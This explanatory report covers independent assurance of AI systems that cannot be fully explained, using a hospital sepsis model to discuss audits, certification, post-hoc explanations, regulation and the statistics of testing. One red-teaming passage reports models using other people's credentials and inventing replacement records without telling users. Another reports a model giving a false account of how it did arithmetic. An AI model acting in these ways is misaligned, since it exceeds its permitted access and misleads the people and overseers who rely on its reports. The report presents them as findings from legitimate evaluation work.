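# Independent assurance of AI systems that cannot be fully explained

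## What is independent AI assurance?

In independent artificial intelligence (AI) assurance, an outside body examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and reports whether the claims made for the system are justified. The outside body may test the system, read its development records and question the people who manage it. Assurance began in accountancy and spread to fields such as cyber security and quality management. It appeals in AI because organisations now use systems whose outputs nobody, including the developers, can fully explain.

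Suppose a hospital is considering a model that predicts sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. *Stop comparing spells*, a paper on reasoning in quantitative medicine, describes such a model. It uses hundreds of variables from a patient's electronic record, such as vital signs, laboratory values and medications, to produce a live score, such as a 73% probability of sepsis in the next six hours. A patient may get this score while looking stable and showing no sign of infection, and the supplier cannot tell the clinicians why the score is high. The model may have detected a subtle drift in the vital signs that comes before a collapse, which would be a reason to escalate care, or the score may reflect an accident of the training data, which would be a reason to ignore the alarm. Hospitals already use such systems widely, and the paper cites external validation studies in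 which their performance fell.

Opponents of compulsory explanation argue, as *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* sets out, that clinicians routinely use the results of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) without being able to explain how the scanner works. The comparison only partly supports the supplier's case, because an engineer somewhere can explain the scanner, while nobody can explain the sepsis model. But it does suggest that, to justify relying on the model, the hospital should ask for evidence from someone competent who has checked it and had no reason to favour it.

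### Explanation and why it is hard to get

Explainability is the degree to which someone can tell people, truthfully and clearly, why a system produced an output. Interpretability concerns how the model works internally. Transparency is the extent to which information about the system reaches the people who deal with it. A supplier can be transparent about a model it cannot explain. It can publish the sources of the training data, the test results and the known failures, and still be unable to explain the 73%.

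Official bodies use "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report by the UK's medical-device regulator, the MHRA, on a March 2025 workshop, at one point links explainability to why an output appeared and interpretability to how the model is working. The US standards agency, NIST, reverses the two in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which it is now revising. There, explainability concerns "how", interpretability concerns "why", and transparency concerns "what happened". When a supplier calls its model explainable, a hospital has to find out which of these questions the explanation answers.

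An assurer also has to find out how much a supplier's explanation covers. Participants in the MHRA workshop distinguished global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour across all its predictions and are useful to regulators, from local explanations, which account for a single output and matter more to clinicians. A supplier might well be able to show that blood pressure counts heavily in the model overall, yet be unable to explain reliably the model's output for an individual patient.

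Secrecy is at most part of the difficulty. The sepsis model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Its engineers can print out every parameter and trace every calculation from the patient's record to the score. The trace is complete, but it is useless to a clinician because it contains no medical reasons. Nobody wrote any in, since developers specify how models learn, but not what they learn (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

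*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes two kinds of opacity. "Training opacity" means that experts cannot say how the training data led to a model's particular parameters. Tiny changes to the data, even to the order of the examples, can lead to a different model. "Inference opacity" means that experts cannot say why the finished model turns a given input into a given output. Examining individual neurons (the network's basic units) does not settle this, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap, so an engineer may find no single neuron for "infection". Researchers can recover parts of what happens inside a network, but Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and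 what people understand of how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow.

### What assurance consists of

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means gathering data on how the system functions, and documents on its design and management. In the hospital, someone runs the sepsis model on the records of past patients and counts the cases it caught, the cases it missed and the false alarms. Evaluating means judging those findings against agreed benchmarks, such as the rate of missed cases that is acceptable on an intensive-care ward. Communicating means giving the conclusion to the people who need it, in a report, a dashboard or a certificate. An assessor can take all three steps without knowing why the model gave the patient in bed 4 a score of 73%.

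Assurance depends heavily on the benchmarks used. The UK guidance even states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". An expert who tells the hospital that the model seems good is giving advice, whereas a second expert could check a report that the model meets a published threshold for missed cases. But some of the 15 people with experience in assurance and related fields interviewed for *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) felt that standards in practice narrow both the assurance process and its results.

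The main techniques are these:

- Impact assessment: anticipating a system's wider effects, for instance on equality, human rights, data protection or the environment.
- Bias audit: examining inputs and outputs for unfair differences, such as more missed sepsis cases in one ethnic group than in another.
- Compliance audit: reviewing whether an organisation keeps to its own policies, to regulation and to the law.
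- Performance testing: running the system on cases with known answers and scoring the results against a benchmark.
- Red teaming: probing the system as an adversary would, in order to bring out harmful outputs.
- Formal verification: establishing, often by mathematical proof, that the system satisfies a precisely stated requirement.
- Certification: an independent body's statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets set requirements.

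In *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, divided AI assurance into two types. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard, through methods such as formal verification, compliance audits and certification. Risk assurance is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it might cause, and includes impact assessments, bias audits and red teaming. The CDEI considered independent assessors essential for compliance assurance but optional for risk assurance, which depends on the judgement of whoever conducts it.

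That seems right for a hospital thinking through its own use of the model, since the hospital's managers will bear the consequences of their own judgement. It seems wrong for a bias audit that the supplier commissions and the hospital only reads, because the supplier has a product to sell and decides which groups to compare and how large a difference matters.

### Who counts as a third party

In accounting, "assurance" has historically implied some separation between the assessor and the assessed. In AI, the word also covers a company's checks on itself, so "independent" or "third-party" is needed to indicate that separation. People disagree about how much separation these terms imply.

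The older usage comes from product testing and certification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard numbered ISO/IEC 17000, comes from two international standards organisations. Conformity assessment is their term for demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements, and they classify each such activity by the interest of whoever performs it:

- First-party: the supplier of the sepsis model tests it. The activity remains first-party if the supplier brings in a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control.
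- Second-party: the hospital tests the model, or another body with a "user interest" does. Consumer groups count here, and so do regulators that enforce consumer protection.
- Third-party: a body tests the model that is independent of the supplier and has no user interest in it.

According to a note in the standard, these labels should not be confused with the parties to a contract. A testing firm paid by the supplier can therefore still do third-party work, as long as the supplier does not control it. The same reading underlies the certification of AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to control its work on AI. ISO/IEC (2025), which sets requirements for the bodies that carry out this certification, explicitly classes it as third-party.

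Groves and her co-authors, who work at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, classify an assessor as a second party if it has a contractual relationship with the organisation it assesses, and as a third party if it does not. Most paid auditors are therefore second parties, because the company under audit usually hires them. A government-appointed auditor could be a third party. Groves and her colleagues concede that the boundary between the two is not always clear in practice.

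Other writers on AI audits are split in the same way. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) also requires that a third party have no contract with the company, and it counts the "big four" accounting firms as second parties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired auditor "external" and reserves "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the company has not hired. Birhane and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, are stricter still and call any auditor with a contract "internal", including the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires.

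In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues (2022) write that a third-party audit is conventionally done by an ostensibly independent party, engaged specifically for the purpose and usually working to standards set beforehand. By that convention, investigations by journalists and academics are not audits, however valuable they are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the companies that build the most capable models, accepts commercial auditors as third parties if they disclose their financial relationships with the company and work on standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. People who move between industry and auditing, in either direction, must also observe a cooling-off period.

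The same assessor can therefore have three labels. A firm that the supplier pays to audit the sepsis model is a third party under ISO/IEC's definitions, a second party under Groves and colleagues', and an internal auditor under Birhane and colleagues'. The classification of regulators also varies. A regulator enforcing consumer protection is a second party under ISO/IEC 17000 because it has a user interest, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives a regulatory agency as an example of a third party.

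The different labels reflect a real disagreement about what corrupts an assessment. ISO/IEC 17000 defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, which it explains as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. A hired auditor can be fully independent in this sense but become less impartial because it hopes to be hired again. People who insist that an assessor have no contract consider the fee reason enough to withhold the label. But an assessor without a contract often can't obtain the supplier's test records or enter its offices. The hospital can learn very little from the words "third-party audit" on a brochure until it knows who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could change the report.

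### The chain of trust

Few hospitals could repeat an auditor's work, so they need a reason to trust the auditor. The CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) explains this kind of trust using the example of a supermarket ready meal. The customer has not inspected the factory. Instead, both the customer and the supermarket rely on food-safety and nutrition standards, and on checks further up the supply chain, such as agricultural standards and quality management in manufacturing.

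The sepsis model needs a similar chain. The patient relies on the clinician, who relies on the hospital to have chosen a sound tool. The hospital relies on an auditor or a certification body, and an accreditation body vouches for the certifier. In the UK this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which the government appoints as the sole national accreditation body. At each step people judge whoever assessed the model rather than the model itself, so an early error can reach the ward unnoticed.

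Four words that suppliers and journalists often run together belong to different points in this chain.

An evaluation measures what the model does. A testing firm runs the model on the records of past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows, and reports the share of sepsis cases it caught. (The UK government's scheme of "measure", "evaluate" and "communicate" puts most of this work under "measure", not "evaluate".) The hospital needs more than this figure to decide whether to buy the model.

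An audit compares evidence with requirements set beforehand. ISO/IEC 17000 describes an audit as obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils the requirements. For example, the requirements might be that a model must catch a stated share of cases in every age group and that its supplier must log each update. The auditor would use the evaluation results to check the first requirement, inspect the logs to check the second, and report a conclusion on both.

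Certification adds a formal statement from an independent body that the requirements have been met. Its meaning depends on which requirements were used and what was assessed against them. For example, a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, covers how the supplier runs its AI work, not the model's ability to detect sepsis. The issuing body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the supplier stops meeting the requirements. According to ISO/IEC, the statement gives no legal guarantee by itself.

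Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that a certifier or other assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in particular activities. A laboratory accredited for one kind of test is therefore not automatically accredited for others. In September 2025 UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

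In practice, people use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Several people Groves and colleagues interviewed, particularly those with a background in financial services, wanted to keep "audit" for work with a precise regulatory meaning. Others found the word useful for selling assurance to clients. *Going pro?* itself uses "certification" for the recognition of individual professionals, whereas ISO/IEC 17000 applies it to products, systems and organisations as well. A supplier that calls its sepsis model "certified" may therefore mean that a laboratory tested the model, that an assessor approved the company's procedures, or that one of its staff passed an examination.

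## What can assurance replace when an explanation is missing?

An auditor's report on the sepsis model will not include the reason the patient in bed 4 scored 73%. How much this matters to the hospital depends on what people wanted the reason for. An explanation can serve at least five purposes, and independent evidence serves some of them far better than others.

### The jobs an explanation does

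Clinicians often ask for an explanation because they want to know whether to believe a model's score. Test evidence can answer that question, and usually does so better than an explanation. Counting the model's correct and incorrect predictions shows how often it is right, which a plausible story about blood pressure cannot do. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, recommend rigorous internal and external validation, which means testing a model both on patients like those it learned from and on patients from elsewhere. They consider this a more direct way to reach the goals people associate with explainability, and caution against requiring explainability of models in clinical use.

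Faults are harder to find without an explanation. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a study of models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text markers in the image, its edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. A tester who ran such a model at a new hospital might see its accuracy fall, but could not tell the developers what to repair.

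Someone who understands a mechanism can also predict what it will do in untested conditions. A structural engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear before anyone builds it. Nobody can do the same for a neural network from its test results, and even a correct result can mislead once conditions change. One network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A tester using those records would have confirmed the ranking, but a hospital that then treated asthmatic patients as low-risk would have withdrawn the care that reduced their risk of death. Independent evidence can only partly replace the ability to predict behavior in new conditions, so the assurer has to limit the conclusion to stated conditions, and someone has to keep measuring the model's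 performance after the hospital installs it.

No amount of evidence about other patients gives a patient the reason for their own score. Grote thinks patients need general information about how the model works, from a consent form or the clinician, more than an explanation of their own score. That may be enough for a patient choosing a treatment, but it is a poor answer for someone refused a loan or parole.

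To contest a decision, a person has to know which facts or assumptions to dispute. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, the chance that a form contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99^130, or nearly three in four. An auditor could correctly report that COMPAS performs well on average while a defendant stays in jail because of an unnoticed typing error. The auditor can check that an appeal route exists and that staff sometimes reverse decisions, but the defendant still needs to see the form to find the error.

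### The substitution argument

The case for relying on assurance in place of an explanation concerns the job of checking reliability. It has three premises:

1. A person who relies on a system's output needs a justified belief that the system is reliable for that use.
2. Tests, together with evidence about how people built and managed the system, can justify this belief without an account of the mechanism.
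3. Medicine already accepts this for some drugs, so to demand more of AI would be a double standard.

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.

Supporters defend the second premise in two ways. According to the version that Grote calls outcome reliabilism, hospitals should judge a model as they judge a drug, preferably by a randomised trial, and should look at what happens to patients as well as at the accuracy of the predictions. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, look instead at the process behind the results. In their "computational reliabilism", clinicians may believe an algorithm's results if the algorithm yields trustworthy results most of the time, and four indicators help to establish that it does:

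- Verification and validation: developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: researchers check whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of it.
- Track record: the system, and the methods used to build it, have a history of successes and failures.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge and approve the results.

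An assurer can examine all four indicators for the sepsis model without looking inside the network. But Grote objects that the indicators are too vague to apply, because nobody has specified how accurate or robust a medical model must be. The formal definition does not help much, because it requires only that a reliable system's next results be more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. A model can therefore pass by being slightly better than a very bad alternative. An assurer needs a threshold from another source, such as a standard or the hospital's own policy.

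Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools cannot solve the problem of opacity. Suppose engineers build a second program to show which variables drive the first. The user sees a convincing heatmap or decision tree but has no reason yet to believe that it matches what the first program does, so the opacity has only moved to the second program. This argument seems sound against an untested tool. However, engineers can measure how closely the second program reproduces the first, and that measurement is itself evidence of reliability. Durán and Jongsma allow for this when they suggest transparency as a further indicator, which they call "necessary, although not sufficient". Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) that this is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliability does not require transparency.

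The comparison with drugs is the weakest of the three premises. Véliz and colleagues reply that aspirin works the same way every year, but many algorithms change as they receive new data, and the world changes too. They imagine a model that learns to predict severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model still predicts severe cancer, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have become dangerous. Nobody notices, because a patient who has had unnecessary surgery looks the same as one whom surgery saved. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial, and not the four indicators, would expose the error.

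A model's performance can change between places as well as over time. Grote warns that a model may fail at another hospital in the same city, whereas people often expect a drug's effect to carry over from a well-designed trial to ordinary practice. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with an X-ray machine rather than a drug, because only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine and they need to recognise when it goes wrong. The paper adds that trials are slow and expensive, and that explanation tools could help developers discard implausible models before a trial begins.

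The argument still supports a narrower conclusion, which is that evidence can justify relying on a particular version of the sepsis model, at hospitals like those in the tests, for as long as someone keeps checking it.

Being justified in believing a system's score does not settle how to act on it either. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups would say they were putting safety first, so choosing between them is a value judgement. Véliz and colleagues worry that an opaque system's recommendations may already contain such a judgement without anyone noticing, for instance when it recommends a course of chemotherapy that favours a longer life over less pain. An assurer can look for this by asking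 what the developers designed the system to optimise.

### Rudin's objection

The substitution argument takes the opaque model as given. Rudin thinks that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should usually build an interpretable model instead, one whose form is constrained so that a user can follow how it reaches its output.

Rudin's main example is an alternative to COMPAS produced by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable, and reports that interpretability can improve accuracy. When her team predicted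 failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

She suggests two possible legal rules. The stronger would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

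Rudin's evidence is strongest for structured data, such as ages, test results and counts of past events. Grote replies that nearly all the recent breakthroughs in medical AI came from deep learning, much of it applied to images, where very simple models may not be feasible. As a compromise, he favours combining deep learning with interpretable components, and cites a network for reading mammograms that imitates how radiologists compare cases. Durán and Jongsma ask whether interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of having AI, but this objection fails where a three-rule list does as well as the commercial product, COMPAS. However, COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin herself thinks it would be interpretable if published. It therefore shows little about models too complicated for anyone to follow.

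The objection is strong for the sepsis model, which uses structured data, on which simple models often do well. Before the hospital accepts an assurer's report in place of an explanation, it could ask the supplier for the comparison in Rudin's weaker rule, which an assurer could run. If a simple scoring system caught as many cases with as few false alarms, the hospital would have no good reason to buy the opaque model.

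### Explanations produced after the fact

Suppliers who keep the opaque model often add a tool that explains its outputs afterwards. A common one is SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a score. To estimate the contribution of a patient's blood pressure, it runs the model once with the real value and once with a randomly chosen one, then takes the difference. It repeats this for combinations of the other inputs and averages the results. LIME, another common tool, fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single case. For images, a saliency map highlights the regions that most affected the output.

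Rudin argues that a separate model built to explain a black box cannot be completely faithful to it, since an explanation that matched the original everywhere would be the original and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when. Even perfect agreement on outputs would not show that the explanation used the same inputs as the model. Because race is correlated with age and criminal record in US data, an explanation could predict COMPAS scores accurately from race even if COMPAS does not use race.

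Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, tested what SHAP reveals using simulated hospital patients, so that they knew every cause in the data. They trained a model to detect kidney disease on 20,000 patients and checked it on another 100,000. The model performed well, with an AUROC of 0.80, meaning that it gave a patient with the disease a higher score than a patient without it 80% of the time. SHAP ranked an insulin prescription as the most important input, although insulin had no effect on kidney disease in the simulation. Diabetes caused both, but diabetes was not among the model's inputs. Smoking, a real cause, came last because high blood pressure already carried the same information. Old age appeared to protect patients, although it actually raised their risk, because the data covered only people in hospital.

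SHAP worked as intended here in describing the patterns the model had learned. The mistake would be to read those patterns as causes and stop a patient's insulin. Carriero and colleagues stress that people could misread a fully transparent model in the same way, so Rudin's remedy does not prevent the mistake.

Some explanation tools also fail to describe the model. Grote reports an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who compared saliency maps from a trained network with maps from a network that had learned nothing. The maps often looked the same, so a clinician reassured by such a map would have been equally reassured by one from a useless model.

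Studies give mixed results on whether explanations make users more accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. By contrast, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a study in which saliency maps made teams of radiologists and AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. The benefit seems to depend on the task and the tool, so an assurer should test whether the explanation helps its intended users.

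Such a test has to include cases in which the AI is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged eight answers from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. When they saw the model's written reasoning or an explanation produced afterwards, they accepted more of its answers, including wrong ones. According to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, one partial remedy is to make people form their own judgement before they see the AI's advice.

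Cinà and colleagues still see a use for explanations of individual outputs. An entry in a patient's record has a clear meaning, whereas a highlighted patch of pixels may mean something different to the model and to the doctor. If SHAP attributes a high sepsis score to a glucose reading that the nurse knows is an error, the nurse has good reason to discount the score. If SHAP lists only sensible factors, the nurse learns little about whether the score is right.

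### Reading the network itself

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to avoid these problems by identifying the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. The tracing showed that this explanation was false, though a user would have had no reason to doubt it.

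But the same researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The "interpretability gap" that Barez and colleagues described in 2026 is still wide. These methods can give an assurer evidence about particular behaviours, such as whether a model uses a suspicious feature. They cannot yet fully explain why a large model produced an arbitrary output, and an assurer who uses them and finds no fault cannot conclude that the model has none.

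### How regulators handle the gap

Aviation regulators have long required developers to show that software does what its designers intended. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted that applicants may be unable to explain a system well enough to show this. It therefore set out separate guidance called "safety risk mitigation". Applicants first do what they can to explain the system and ensure the quality of the learning process, then assess how much risk remains. If too much remains, they add protection around the AI, such as a monitor that checks its outputs and can switch control to a conventional backup system. An assurer can test the monitor and the backup by ordinary engineering methods, which makes this protection a stronger substitute for explanation than a test report alone. It is less useful where no safe backup exists.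 For example, a hospital can return to its old sepsis checklist only if staff still know how to use it.

The medical-device standard BS/AAMI 34971 includes a similar concession. According to the MHRA workshop report, manufacturers of opaque systems should justify the missing explanation and provide appropriate mitigations. The workshop, which does not represent formal MHRA policy, tried out three kinds of explanation on OncoFlow, a tool that matches cancer patients with treatments: a written statement of how the system works, a step-by-step display of its reasoning, and SHAP-style charts. Participants wanted the display to show what information the system had left out, such as a patient's social circumstances. They also pointed out that SHAP and LIME rely on models that themselves need explaining. The false-trust experiment is another reason for caution, because a display of reasoning may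 persuade clinicians even when the recommendation is wrong.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concentrates on people affected by decisions. *Part 2* of its guidance on explaining AI, written with the Alan Turing Institute, helps organisations choose a suitably interpretable model and use extra tools where the model is a black box. The guidance is good practice, not a statutory code. *Annexe 3* sets out the weaknesses of each tool. For example, LIME's account of a case can change greatly if the user slightly changes the definition of "nearby" cases, and SHAP assumes that inputs vary independently, which a patient's vital signs do not. The ICO suggests combining other methods with counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the inputs would have altered the result.

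### Duties to give reasons

Some laws entitle the affected person to reasons, and a company cannot meet these duties by showing that an auditor approved its system.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision is permitted, the person affected may ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Rudin complained in 2018 that nobody knew whether the explanation had to be accurate or complete. The EU's Court of Justice partly answered this in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check. It ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but explaining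 how different data would have changed the outcome may help.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires organisations to tell people about significant automated decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO says the Act's data protection provisions are now in force. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a person refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. The EU's AI Act provides for explanations of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the main elements of the decision.

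The GDPR's rules on automated decisions clearly cover a lender that lets a model refuse applicants, but probably not the sepsis score, because a clinician decides what to do with it. An auditor can sample the lender's refusal letters, alter the factor given as the reason in each one, and check whether the model's decision changes. If the decision often stays the same, the lender is giving applicants false reasons and must either give true ones or stop using the model for that decision.

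## What can testing from the outside establish?

An auditor can check the lender's refusal letters by only submitting applications and reading the decisions. This is called black-box access, because the auditor sees inputs and outputs but not the model's internals or the company's records. The method is older than modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) analysed how much confidence the same kind of testing can give in programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. This testing lets an auditor estimate how often a system fails on cases like those in the test, but for rare failures the margin of error can be far larger than the failure rate the buyer cares about.

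### From a claim to a result

The auditor first has to get the supplier to make a claim that testing could show to be false. "Highly accurate" is too vague a description of the sepsis model to test. The supplier might instead claim that version 3.2, used on adult general wards with the alarm set to sound at a score of 60%, catches at least 70% of sepsis cases six hours before clinicians diagnose them and raises no more than eight alarms for each case it catches. The claim should include the alarm setting because a lower setting catches more cases but also produces more false alarms. A supplier who could choose the setting after seeing the results would choose whichever one looked best.

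With a large language model, the test conditions also include how much computing power it may use on each task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the usual limits changed the measured capability of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps.

The auditor next chooses which metrics to report. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. A program that never raised an alarm would be right about the other 980, so its accuracy would be 98%, but it would miss every case. The auditor therefore reports two figures that nurses would care about, the share of sepsis cases the model caught and the share of its alarms that were correct. A model that caught 16 of the 20 cases and raised false alarms for 98 other patients would have caught 80% of cases, but only 14% of its alarms would have been correct.

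The developer must not have seen the test cases. If engineers have tuned the model on them, a high test score shows only that the model fits those patients. The auditor collects records from hospitals that supplied no training data, includes every admission over a set period instead of choosing the straightforward ones, and withholds the outcomes from the developer. To establish which patients actually had sepsis, two clinicians might review each record without seeing the model's score, with a third to settle disagreements.

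The right answer is harder to establish for a chatbot. *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) describes the early experience of a panel that advises the UK's Government Digital Service. The panel found the outputs of language models hard to test even when the system looks up authoritative documents before it answers, and especially hard when a public body has no set of questions with good answers. Without such a set, an auditor has to commission the answers before testing can start.

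The auditor tests the version and settings named in the claim and logs every input and output. Crashes and missing scores count as results, since a nurse on the ward would have had no score either. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so each question needs several runs.

Then the auditor estimates the uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of audits. With 16 cases caught out of 20, the interval runs from roughly 56% to 94%, so the claim of 70% could still be false. With 160 caught out of 200, it narrows to about 74% to 85%, which supports the claim. Because only one patient in 50 develops sepsis, the auditor would need about 10,000 patient records to find those 200 cases. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that helps budget tests by continuing them where the uncertainty is high and stopping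 them where the estimate is already precise.

The final report states the claim, the version, where the records came from and when, every metric the parties agreed on beforehand, the intervals, and the failures the auditor found. Its conclusion applies to adult general wards at hospitals like those in the sample, not to children or intensive care.

### Typical cases, small groups and worst cases

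Testers can run performance tests, bias audits and red-teaming exercises with black-box access, but they choose cases differently for each, and how they choose them limits what they can conclude.

A performance test needs cases in the same proportions as in actual use, because the failure rate in the test estimates the failure rate on the ward only if the proportions match. Such a sample is poorly suited to a bias audit because it contains too few people from small groups. If an ethnic group makes up 3% of patients, 1,000 records will include about 30 of its members, and probably no more than one or two with sepsis. For a bias audit, the auditor has to collect extra records from small groups and then compare the groups. What the auditor compares also matters, because a model can raise alarms at the same rate in two groups but miss far more true cases in one of them.

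Red teamers look for inputs that cause harm rather than typical ones, and adapt each attempt to the last response. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes automating this search with AI agents that alter a model's tasks and surroundings to provoke misbehaviour. The agents found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

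A single finding like this refutes a claim that the model never does such things, but it does not show how often the model does them. If 40 out of 1,000 attacks succeed, that does not mean 4% of users will meet the problem, because the attackers did not behave like ordinary users. If all 1,000 fail, the auditor has learned only that these attackers did not succeed in the time they had. When its audits expose a gap, OpenAI builds a fixed set of tests around the failure so that it can compare later models on the same cases.

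### What a thousand clean tests show

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 representative tests and sees no failures at all. It would be tempting to report a failure rate of zero. Butler and Finelli's model of software failure gives a better answer. They assume that each input has the same probability *p* of causing a failure, independently of the others. The probability that *n* inputs all pass is then

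(1 − *p*)^*n*

The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 1,000 clean tests it is 0.3%. A hospital that generated 50,000 scores a year could therefore see 150 failures a year from a model that had passed every test.

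The bound means that if the true rate were 0.3% or higher, a run of 1,000 clean tests would happen at most one time in 20. People easily misread it as a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.3%. To state a probability for the rate itself, the auditor would also need a view of how likely different rates were before testing began.

The amount of testing needed rises quickly as the claimed failure rate falls. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, an auditor needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the auditor needs about 475,000 tests in total, with no second failure. Butler and Finelli considered a much stricter target from aviation, a one-in-a-billion chance that the software fails during a 10-hour flight. A tester running one copy of such a system should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once,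 the expected wait falls to 114 years.

Replaying cases faster than real time can shorten testing. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. A computer can replay a hospital stay for the sepsis model in moments, but, as Butler and Finelli point out, the tester also has to determine whether each answer is correct. At ten minutes a record, reviewing 300,000 records would take one clinician about 28 years of full-time work.

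Butler and Finelli examined two ways around the problem, and neither worked. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend had continued, they would have needed to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

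The other way is to have separate teams write several versions and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. A hospital that buys a second AI model to check the first should expect something similar, particularly if both models were trained on similar records. It cannot multiply the two failure rates unless someone has measured how often the models fail on the same patients.

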